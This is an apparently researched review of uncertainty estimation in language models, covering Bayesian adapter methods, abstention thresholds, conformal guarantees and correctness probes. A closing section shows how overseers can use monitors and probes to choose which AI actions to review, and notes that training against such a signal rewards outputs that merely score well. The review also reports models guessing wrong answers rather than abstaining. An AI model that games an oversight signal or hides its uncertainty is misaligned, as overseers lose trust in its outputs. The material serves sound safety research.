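| (0, 10) | 20 | 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.73 |

The first two activations get the same ordinary prediction, but the first has far more training evidence behind it. Each training example adds p(1 − p)hh′ to the curvature, where p is the predicted probability and hh′ is the matrix of products of the entries of h. S is the inverse of the total curvature, which also includes a constant from the prior. About 950 training examples with h = (1, 0) would reduce the variance in that direction to 0.01. The variance of 10 in the second direction means that hardly any training examples had activations pointing that way. For h = (0, 1), about 26% of the plausible weight settings would give a negative logit, and so the answer "no".

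The last row illustrates the main theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues. In ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, ordinary confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data. Accounting for uncertainty in the last layer alone caps this confidence, at 0.73 in this example for activations in the second direction. The theorem covers binary ReLU classifiers, and language models differ from these in several ways, so it gives a reason to try the method on language models but doesn't guarantee a similar cap.

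Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant, so it would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same confidence. The Laplace method divides each logit by a factor that depends on h, so it can change which answers look riskiest and, at least in principle, improve discrimination as well as calibration. But the factor is always positive, so averaging with this formula can move a wrong "yes" closer to 50% but cannot turn it into a "no".

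### Unfamiliar activations and wrong answers

The last-layer Laplace method and a correctness probe both use activations, but a probe learns from graded answers which directions are associated with mistakes, while the Laplace variance h′Sh measures how far h extends in directions where the training data only loosely determined the layer's weights. Computing this variance requires the layer's training examples, but not grades for the model's own answers.

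The variance therefore measures unfamiliarity, and a familiar activation can still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked whether Barack Obama was born in Chicago, and the strong link between the two names produces h = (1, 0). The model answers "yes" with 88% confidence, and averaging over the weights doesn't change that figure. More training examples with similar activations would reduce the variance further. A correctness probe might learn from such mistakes, although Cheang and colleagues found that probes detected them poorly.

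A more accurate posterior would not necessarily help. Di Sipio (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, put a Bayesian output layer on DistilBERT, a small language model, and gave it easy three-option questions, such as which planet is known as the Red Planet. The layer had only about 7,000 weights, so he could sample from its posterior without assuming it was Gaussian. The model was still highly confident in at least one wrong answer.

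There is better evidence that last-layer uncertainty shows whether a model has learned a task at all. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained small transformers to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt. These models can memorize their training problems long before they can solve new ones. Disagreement among sampled weights fell sharply when the models began to solve new problems, so it could reveal the change without labelled test answers. Disagreement also rose when the researchers replaced some answers in the prompt with random ones, which changed the activations but not the weights or their posterior.

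### Extending the method to adapters

A LoRA adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W₀ it adapts, and the model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. Fine-tuning on small training sets tends to make the adapted model overconfident. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights, a method they call Laplace-LoRA. They argue that Bayesian methods are more useful for fine-tuning than for pretraining, which uses far more data and leaves models fairly well calibrated.

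Their adapters for Llama 2 7B had about 6 million weights, so a full covariance matrix would still have about 36 trillion entries. They ignored correlations between weights in different layers and approximated each layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. One of these could still have 4,096 rows and columns, about as many as the model's own weight matrices, so they compressed it further.

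Laplace-LoRA computes the variance of a logit from d, the logit's gradient with respect to the adapter weights. The variance is d′Sd, so d takes the place of h in the last-layer formula. Questions with several options have several logits that vary together. For these, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues drew random sets of logits, turned each set into probabilities and averaged them, which worked considerably better than formulas like the sigmoid one above. The method also sets the width of the prior from the training data, so it needs no separate validation set.

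Later methods avoid computing the curvature:

- *BLoB* (2024) learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning. Each entry of A has a mean and a variance, and every training step uses a random draw from them. The loss rewards accurate predictions and penalizes distributions that stray far from the prior, an approach called variational inference.
- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a finished adapter and adds random noise to its weights. A simple search finds the largest amount of noise that barely worsens performance on a reference dataset.
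- ScalaBL, from Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, puts a short random vector s between the two matrices, giving W₀ + B diag(s) A. With adapters of rank 8 on a 7-billion-parameter model, it adds 16 numbers to each adapted matrix, where BLoB adds more than 28,000. The researchers used it on a model with 32 billion parameters.

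Some methods from 2026 introduce randomness in other ways. An adapter of rank 8 is the sum of eight simple components. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) learns a probability that each component is switched on, then averages predictions over ten random combinations. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) lets the amount of noise depend on the input.

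### Results on multiple-choice questions

Most evidence for these methods comes from fine-tuning on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where the model doesn't have to write its own answer. Researchers take the probabilities of the option letters, or of words such as "true" and "false", and rescale them to sum to 1.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering nine methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on related models that also take images. It comes from the group that developed ScalaBL, so it is not a neutral source on that method. The table gives some of its results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four training runs. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two names or nouns fits a blank. The small version has 640 training questions and the large version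 has 10,234.

| Method | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge ECE | Winogrande small accuracy | Winogrande small ECE | Winogrande large ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.2% | 0.079 | 76.0% | 0.227 | 0.053 |
| Plain LoRA with temperature scaling | 91.2% | 0.028 | 76.0% | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 91.7% | 0.065 | 76.0% | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9% | 0.429 | 76.0% | 0.189 | 0.023 |
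| BLoB | 91.7% | 0.030 | 77.1% | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Training-free method | 91.1% | 0.065 | 76.1% | 0.199 | 0.041 |
| ScalaBL | 92.2% | 0.036 | 76.1% | 0.125 | 0.023 |

BLoB and ScalaBL calibrated the model much better than plain LoRA did, but temperature scaling did about as well on ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on that test because the model could already answer about 91% of the questions, so the test mostly measures how well a method corrects overconfidence.

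The Bayesian methods helped more when training data were scarce and the model had something to learn. On the small version of Winogrande, BLoB had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, even though temperature scaling used about 30,000 labelled validation questions. A developer with that many would normally use most of them for training, so the comparison understates the practical advantage of methods that need no validation set. With 10,234 training questions, plain LoRA was already fairly well calibrated and the differences were small.

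Laplace-LoRA was very poorly calibrated on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 0.429. Only about 12% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.12 of that. Most of the error must have come from underconfidence in correct answers. ECE also grew with model size, from 0.057 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.457 at 14 billion. The Gaussian over the weights was probably too wide. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that a wide prior lowers confidence on ordinary inputs as well as on those far from the training data.

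This failure does not occur everywhere. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan et al., 2026) compared its own method with earlier ones on Llama 2 7B. Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 0.261 to 0.075 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.308 to 0.078 on the small Winogrande set, while temperature scaling reached 0.046 and 0.128, respectively. Laplace-LoRA can work well, but a developer would need to check it on each new model and task, using the labelled questions that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

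Di Sipio, who was not proposing a new method, found a smaller benefit. He fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on commonsense questions and applied the Laplace approximation to its output layer. The approximation improved calibration modestly and, when the model could abstain, only slightly raised its accuracy on the questions it answered.

These comparisons give little evidence about discrimination, where Bayesian methods could in theory do more than temperature scaling. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues report accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and prediction loss, but not AUROC. BLoB had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on the small Winogrande set (0.341 against 0.366), although some of this gain came from its higher accuracy. This Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options, so these figures are not comparable with Brier scores for a single confidence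 score.

### Questions unlike the training data

If unfamiliar inputs raise the variance, Bayesian methods should help most when the test questions differ from the training questions. Lin and colleagues report results for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The table gives ECE on the OpenBookQA test set, on ARC-Challenge, and on health and law questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

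| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.098 | 0.222 | 0.342 | 0.352 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.174 | 0.227 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.054 | 0.213 | 0.335 | 0.336 |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.176 | 0.239 |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.164 | 0.253 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.165 |

Every method became less reliable as the questions moved further from elementary science. The models answered only about 37% of the law questions correctly, and even the best method had an ECE of 0.165 on those questions. Temperature scaling again did about as well as most of the Bayesian methods, although it does not account for whether an input is unfamiliar.

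The last-layer version did well on OpenBookQA but was hardly better than plain LoRA elsewhere. This may be because earlier layers turn an unfamiliar question into a familiar final activation, which leaves the last layer nothing unusual to detect, but the prediction losses are evidence against this. On health questions, the last-layer version reduced the loss from 2.09 to 1.31, slightly below the 1.35 of the version that covered all the adapter weights. Such a large drop in loss is hard to reconcile with an almost unchanged ECE, so this result needs repeating before anyone rules out last-layer methods for unfamiliar questions.

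Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues tested a different kind of change by adding random noise to medical scans and asking yes-or-no questions about them. All the methods became less accurate. With the heaviest noise, plain LoRA still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, the training-free method and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

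Their clearest result in favor of Bayesian methods came from active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The task was to match a graph to one of four equations. Each run began with 10 labelled examples and repeatedly added the 10 that seemed most informative. For the Bayesian methods, these were the examples on which sampled weights disagreed most, and for the other methods they were the examples with the highest entropy. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower prediction loss than the non-Bayesian methods. Better calibration may explain this rather than a better choice of examples, since the Bayesian methods were also better calibrated when trained on so few. Training one kind of model on the examples selected with another would separate the two effects.

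### Longer text

There is much less evidence about text longer than an option letter. Lin and colleagues measured how well models predicted each next token in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method lowered the loss from 1.75 to 1.66 and was slightly better calibrated than plain LoRA. But the model was predicting existing articles, so this does not show whether it could detect false claims in its own writing.

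They also tested models on MATH problems that require written reasoning. The table gives the calibration error of the reasoning, in percentage points, and the accuracy of the final answers from Qwen2.5-14B.

| Method | Calibration error of reasoning | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 49.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 10.7 | 49.9% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1 | 49.8% |
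| BLoB | 8.4 | 47.2% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.8 | 51.1% |

The Bayesian methods had a larger advantage over temperature scaling here than on most of the multiple-choice tests. The differences were smaller on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where calibration error was 8.9 for temperature scaling and 6.3 for Bayesian-LoRA. In both cases, the calibration error applies to the chain of thought, not the final answer. A model can be well calibrated about the next step of a solution even when its uncertainty does not indicate that the final answer will be wrong.

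For generated text, Coscia and colleagues measured BaLoRA's accuracy. They had models write a response and took the first relevant keyword, such as "true", as the answer. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 71.2% with plain LoRA to 78.6% with BaLoRA. Their evidence on uncertainty comes from other fields. In predictions of an electronic property of porous materials, BaLoRA's uncertainty followed its errors more closely than disagreement among an ensemble of LoRA models did.

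### Computational cost

Bayesian adapters add little to training time but much more to the time needed to answer a question. Lin and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA increased training time by about 12% and BLoB by about 11%, whereas an ensemble of three adapters tripled it. Compared with plain LoRA, answering a question took 4.4 times as long with Laplace-LoRA, 1.9 times as long with the last-layer version of Laplace, and 6.3 times as long with BLoB using four random draws of the weights. Bayesian-LoRA took 2.8 times as long with four draws and 1.5 times as long with two.

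Many studies use ten draws, which means running the whole model ten times for each question. The runs can happen one after another, so they need not take more memory. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs but must compute gradients for every new question, and Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues found that its memory use grew steeply with the size of the model. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation. Developers who don't need the uncertainty estimate for a particular question can run BaLoRA or Bayesian-LoRA with only the average weights, which takes no longer than plain LoRA.

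## Which signal best decides when to abstain

The best signal for deciding when to abstain has so far depended on the model and the questions, and few studies have compared the main kinds. Using any of them requires a rule for turning an uncertainty score into a decision. The right rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and AUROC alone doesn't show whether a score can support that rule.

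### The threshold for answering

The threshold for answering under a penalty, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing expected scores. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)c = p(1 + c) − c

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above 0, which means

p > c/(1 + c)

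If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.8. If the harm and the good are equal, it is 0.5.

Conversely, a threshold of t is right for a penalty of t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating both numbers in a test's instructions so that models can adjust their caution. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) If the test doesn't state a threshold, no model is best in general, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models. The threshold of about 39% that Kumaran and colleagues inferred from Gemma 3 27B's behavior would suit a task in which a wrong answer loses only 0.63 points.

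A score needs both calibration and discrimination to work with this rule. In the earlier example of ten answers, seven right and three wrong, a penalty of 4 sets the threshold for answering at 0.8. The sorted score ranks the answers perfectly, but both its values, 0.99 and 0.90, are above the threshold, so the system answers every question and gets 7 − 12 = −5 points. With the calibrated flat score of 0.7, the system refuses all ten questions and gets 0. A score with both properties would get 7. Poor calibration does more damage than poor ranking in this example, but it is also easier to fix.

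Many studies instead set a target for the error rate among the questions a system answers, but a system can meet that target while giving answers it would do better to withhold. Suppose five answers each have a 95% chance of being right and five have a 65% chance. Answering all ten gives an expected error rate of 20%, which matches the threshold of 0.8. But with a penalty of 4, each of the first five answers earns 0.75 points on average and each of the others loses 0.75, so the total is 0. Answering only the first five earns 3.75.

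### Choosing a threshold from graded answers

The simplest way to meet a target error rate is to grade some held-out answers and use the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the target. Phillips and colleagues did this with 150 questions for each model and dataset. The method has no formal guarantee, and 150 questions are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If 60 of the 150 answers are accepted and six of those are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 20%. Choosing the most permissive threshold also favors thresholds that did well on those questions by chance.

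Conformal methods correct for this. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses one of them, conformal risk control, on answers that a model reaches by a vote among several chains of reasoning. The method counts a loss of 1 when the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 when it gives a right one or abstains. For n graded questions and a target of α, it uses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

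The extra 1 allows for the system getting the next question wrong. With 200 graded questions and a target of 5%, the formula permits nine wrong answers, rather than the ten it would permit without the extra 1. With fewer than 19 graded questions, no threshold qualifies, so the system must refuse every question.

In return, the chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is at most 5%. This is an average over all the sets of questions the developer might have graded, so the chance can be higher for an unlucky set. The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. If the system answers only a fifth of them, a quarter of its answers could be wrong within the guarantee. *Pause and Reflect* points out that a system that always abstains also meets the target. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the system must then refuse many more questions.

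The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the graded questions and the new one would be equally likely in any order. A random sample of last month's questions meets this condition for the rest of that month's, but may not for next month's if users bring new topics or the developer updates the model. Phillips and colleagues give such changes as an example of why they don't claim conformal validity for their own thresholds.

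*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, finds that the reported risk also depends on how the graders decide whether a query is right. For instance, a grader that runs each query and checks the result can pass a wrong query that happens to return the right rows, and a conformal threshold set using its labels does not limit the errors it misses.

No threshold can avoid refusals altogether when the model makes more errors than the target allows. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a result by Kotte for a model with an error rate of μ. Any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data must refuse at least this share of questions:

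(μ − α)/(1 − α)

Suppose a model gets a share μ of questions wrong and has a perfect uncertainty score, so it refuses only questions it would get wrong. If it refuses a share r of all questions, the error rate among its remaining answers is (μ − r)/(1 − r). To lower that rate to a target α, it must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. For a model that gets 30% of questions wrong and a target of 5%, the minimum is 26%. The small models that Phillips and colleagues tested on open-ended medical exam questions were wrong 77% to 83% of the time, so they would have had to refuse at least 73% to 80% of the questions to reach an error rate of 15%.

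Developers can also train a model to abstain instead of setting a threshold outside it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. An external threshold is also easier to change. A company that decides errors are more harmful than it had thought can raise the threshold the same day without any training.

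### Semantic entropy and correctness probes

Phillips and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a probe and a score based on repeated samples. They gave four small models 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ and the medical exam questions. They used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing thresholds and 15% for testing. They computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. The correctness probe was a logistic regression on the activation just before the model began its answer.

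The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. The correlation is the rank correlation between the two scores, and the last column shows the AUROC when a second logistic regression combines them.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Correlation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 | 0.785 |
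| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy did better for Llama and Ministral, the probe did better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma. With only 150 test questions per model, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.045, so a larger test could change the result for any one model. Averaged over the four models, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC on all three datasets. But the probe had to score each question before the model answered it, and Orgad and colleagues found a much stronger signal in activations from the answer.

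Semantic entropy can make a strict target for the error rate hard to meet. It is exactly 0 whenever all ten samples have the same meaning, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same score. Suppose 80 answers have a semantic entropy of 0 and 12 of them are wrong. The system can accept all 80, with an error rate of 15%, or none of them. Accepting answers with higher entropy as well will usually raise the error rate. Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of 0, including some wrong ones. The probe gave those answers a range of scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones.

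The correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 suggest that the two signals contain partly different information, so combining them should help. On TriviaQA, combining them raised AUROC above that of semantic entropy alone for Qwen and Gemma but lowered it for Llama and Ministral. The detailed results are more mixed than Phillips and colleagues suggest when they describe the gains from combining as fairly consistent. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved AUROC in only five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Adding it to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, a weaker score that takes much less compute, improved AUROC in ten of the 12.

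Some of the combination's losses may come from how Phillips and colleagues trained it. They fitted the second regression on the same answers as the probe, so the probe looked more accurate on those answers than it would on new questions, and the regression probably gave it too much weight. The largest loss fits this explanation. For Ministral on the medical exam questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe only 0.569, while the combination had 0.628. A developer could avoid the problem by fitting the combination on answers the probe had not seen.

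Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and averaged the gap between each target and the actual error rate on the test questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut this gap from 21.5 percentage points to 5.7. For Ministral on BioASQ, it cut the gap only from 7.1 to 6.1, although the gap for the token log-probability fell from 18.7 to 7.0. For Qwen on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy increased the gap from 19.7 to 38.9. The probe can therefore fix the problem of tied scores, but it can also make the error rate less predictable, particularly when a threshold is set using few graded answers.

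The combination that took the least compute paired the correctness probe with a probe that predicts semantic entropy, so it needed no repeated samples. On TriviaQA its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for actual semantic entropy. On the two medical datasets it was 0.03 to 0.04 lower. A developer with an open model and several hundred graded answers could get most of the benefit of sampling without generating the extra samples, at least on short factual questions.

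### Ensemble disagreement and probes

In a comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, ensembles predicted estimated epistemic loss much better than probes did, but the comparison did not measure the accuracy of answers. They estimated epistemic loss at each of 1,280 positions in recent web text as the KL divergence between a group of models' next-token distributions and a stronger model's. They then tried to predict this estimate from three scores: the spread between the models, the entropy of one model, and a linear probe on that model's activations.

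The table gives R² for the largest models they tested in each family. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| Family | Parameters per model | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
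| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread did best in all four families. But it did worse than entropy in the very small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, so its advantage may appear only in larger models.

The probe's results are weak evidence of how much information the activations contain. An R² of −1.349 means its squared error was 2.3 times that of a constant guess, so the training had failed. The probe was fitted and validated on 1,536 labelled positions from only 48 passages. Other researchers have trained useful correctness probes on fewer labels, but those probes had to distinguish right from wrong answers, while this one had to predict a numerical distance at arbitrary points in web text. Stronger regularization would at least have brought its predictions closer to the average.

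The target also favors spread. With geometric pooling, a group's average distance from the stronger model equals the group's spread plus the distance from the pooled prediction to the stronger model, so spread is part of the number it is used to predict. True epistemic loss divides in the same way, so the overlap is legitimate there, but correctness has no such division. Disagreement about wording raises both the spread and the target. If the stronger model shares the group's mistake, all the distances can be small while the answer is false. The Qwen test is especially open to this problem because its stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as the models under test.

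A fairer test would use the same questions for a correctness probe, an ensemble of separately trained language models and a Bayesian method, and would score all three against graded answers. Nobody seems to have published one. The nearest studies each cover part of it:

- *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares an ensemble of five LoRA adapters with Bayesian-LoRA and Laplace-LoRA on the same prompts. It measures accuracy when each method answers 80% of the questions, a measure that would suit probes equally well. But adapters on one base model keep only a fraction of the disagreement between independent models.
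- *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) sets a learned error predictor against an ensemble, but for image classifiers. On two datasets, a small network trained to predict the classifier's loss ranked errors better than a single classifier's confidence, with or without temperature scaling. It could not improve on an ensemble of five classifiers.
- *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) crosses the line between two of the approaches. It fits Bayesian linear models to a language model's activations, layer by layer, then combines their results to predict whether the answer is right. The uncertainty here concerns the weights of the probe, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

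The image result is the best evidence that a good ensemble can make a learned error predictor unnecessary. It may not carry over to language models, because separately trained versions share many more errors than their disagreement reveals. Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that comparing different companies' models brings gains is more directly relevant, but their baseline was repeated sampling from one model, not a probe.

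### Computation and graded answers

The table compares the extra computation and graded answers each method needs for a service that answers 100,000 questions. It gives the extra computation as an equivalent number of ordinary answers, assuming that all the models are about the same size. Every method needs some graded answers to set its threshold, and the table assumes 200. The probe also needs graded answers for training, so the table adds 700, the number Phillips and colleagues used for each dataset.

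| Score | Extra computation | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | 200 |
| Correctness probe | Almost none | 900 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 1,000,000 answers, plus comparing their meanings | 200 |
| One answer from each of four other models | 400,000 answers, plus comparing their meanings | 200 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | About 180,000 answers | 200 |

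The probe's extra answers need grading only once, while sampling or running other models adds computation for every question. At a minute per answer, a person could grade the additional 700 in about 12 hours. For a service with many users, paying for that time costs far less than generating a million more answers, but for a few hundred questions a month, sampling is simpler. The probe's advantage may shrink on specialist questions, because a doctor or lawyer may need much longer to grade each answer.

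Ensembles and semantic entropy compute their scores without labels, so the scores can't pick up peculiarities of the graded questions. But this is a smaller advantage than it seems, because both methods still need graded answers to set their thresholds.

A small set of labels also limits how complex a probe can usefully be. With 600 training examples in each subject area, Kale found that logistic regression gave better-calibrated estimates of correctness than neural networks with one or two hidden layers. The larger networks overfitted. A developer who wants a better probe should therefore grade more answers before making the probe more complex.

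A score that uses only the question can also save computation. A service that refuses 30% of 100,000 questions before answering them avoids generating 30,000 answers. Semantic entropy doesn't save this computation unless a probe predicts it, because the system must generate all the samples before it can decide whether to abstain.

### How often current models guess

Most users depend on a model's own decision to abstain, because they have no separate uncertainty score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this decision with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, so a model should score best by answering only when its probability of being right is above 0.5.

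The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This metric is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. This differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

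Current models differ widely on this measure. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. It also ranks Astra second among all models in factual accuracy, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model more willing to admit when it doesn't know one.

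A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model could get 0% by refusing every question. The measure also ignores right answers, so it doesn't show how many a cautious model withheld.

The net score avoids this problem but fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore more than half. With a penalty of 4, its score would fall to 79 − 48 = 31. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would need an accuracy of 68% to match Claude Fable 5.2 with a penalty of 1, but only 41% with a penalty of 4. The model with the highest net score may therefore be a poor choice where wrong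 answers do more harm, such as in a clinic.

Developers can also change this behavior a great deal from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not comparable with the November results. A company that relies on a model's own refusals should measure them again after every update.

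### Passing a question on

Refusing is not the only alternative to answering. The system can search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or it can send the question to a larger model. Let q be the probability that this second attempt gives the right answer and k be its cost in points. Its expected score is q(1 + c) − c − k, so the system should answer directly only if

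p > q − k/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 4 points, passing a question to a larger model carries a deduction of 0.25 points, and the larger model is right 90% of the time, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Passing a question on then earns 0.25 points on average after the deduction, so it is also better than refusing.

This calculation is too optimistic if q is the larger model's average accuracy over all questions. Questions a small model is unsure about tend to be harder for the larger model too. If the larger model gets only 70% of these right, passing them on loses 0.75 points per question, and refusing would be better. The larger model therefore needs its own uncertainty score and threshold for refusing.

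In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) designed a score for deciding when to pass a question on. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and, without generating a reply, apply its output layer to activations from many layers and token positions. This gives a probability of "Yes" at each position in each layer. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with the most weight on the final layer and token. The method needs only one pass through the question and no training, so it needs neither repeated samples nor graded answers.

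The score was not very accurate. For Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the score's AUROC was 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on science questions. Computing the score from only the final layer and token worked just as well on both. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the question's text is under the model, had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58.

Even so, a weak score can be good enough for deciding when to search. Chen and colleagues found a threshold at which Phi-3-mini searched for fewer of the TriviaQA questions and was at least as accurate as when it searched every time. Looking up something the model already knows wastes one search, whereas refusing to answer loses a right answer. A developer can therefore set the threshold so that most doubtful questions go to the search engine, even if many of those searches are unnecessary.

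Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it can't settle an ambiguous question. No alternative, such as a search engine or a larger model, can help when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the uncertainty score misses the error, because the system then answers directly.

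## Which signal best supports human oversight

People who oversee an AI system need an uncertainty signal to help them choose which actions to review, as well as to decide when the system should refuse to answer. The system may take thousands of actions a day, such as editing files or sending messages, and its overseers can review only a few. Some actions will occur in situations that the signal's designers did not anticipate. Developers may also train a model to score well on the signal, which rewards high-scoring outputs whether or not they are good.

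### Fifty reviews for a thousand actions

Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful, and people have time to review 50. If they chose 50 at random, they would find one harmful action on average. With a perfect signal, they would find all 20, and the other 30 reviews would go to harmless actions.

Real signals fall in between, and their AUROC can be a poor guide to how many harmful actions they help reviewers find. For example, signal A spreads 12 of the 20 harmful actions evenly through its 50 highest scores and the other eight evenly through the remaining 950. Signal B gives its 50 highest scores to harmless actions and the next 20 to all 20 harmful ones.

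| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Harmful actions found in 50 reviews | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful actions found in 70 reviews | 12 | 20 |

Signal B is an extreme case, but AUROC always averages over every possible threshold, while an overseer uses only one. Overseers should therefore compare signals by the share of harmful actions each one flags within the number of reviews available.

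Some studies report the share of cases a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, which is easier to apply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that look for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. At the same rates, the probe would catch about nine of the 20 harmful actions and the language model 11, each with about ten false alarms.

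Either monitor would use only about 20 of the 50 reviews, so the overseers should lower the threshold. They have enough reviews for a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The probe caught many more cases at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, but here those rates would produce 196 to 392 false alarms, too many for the reviewers, though a second automated monitor could handle them.

### The theoretical case for disagreement

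A probe learns from labelled examples, so a new kind of problem may not resemble anything in its training data. Disagreement between models could give a warning without such examples. The argument has four steps:

1. Several models fit the evidence so far, and at least one of them is right.
2. If every model that fits the evidence approves of an action, the right one does too.
3. The system can therefore act when they all approve and ask a person when they do not.
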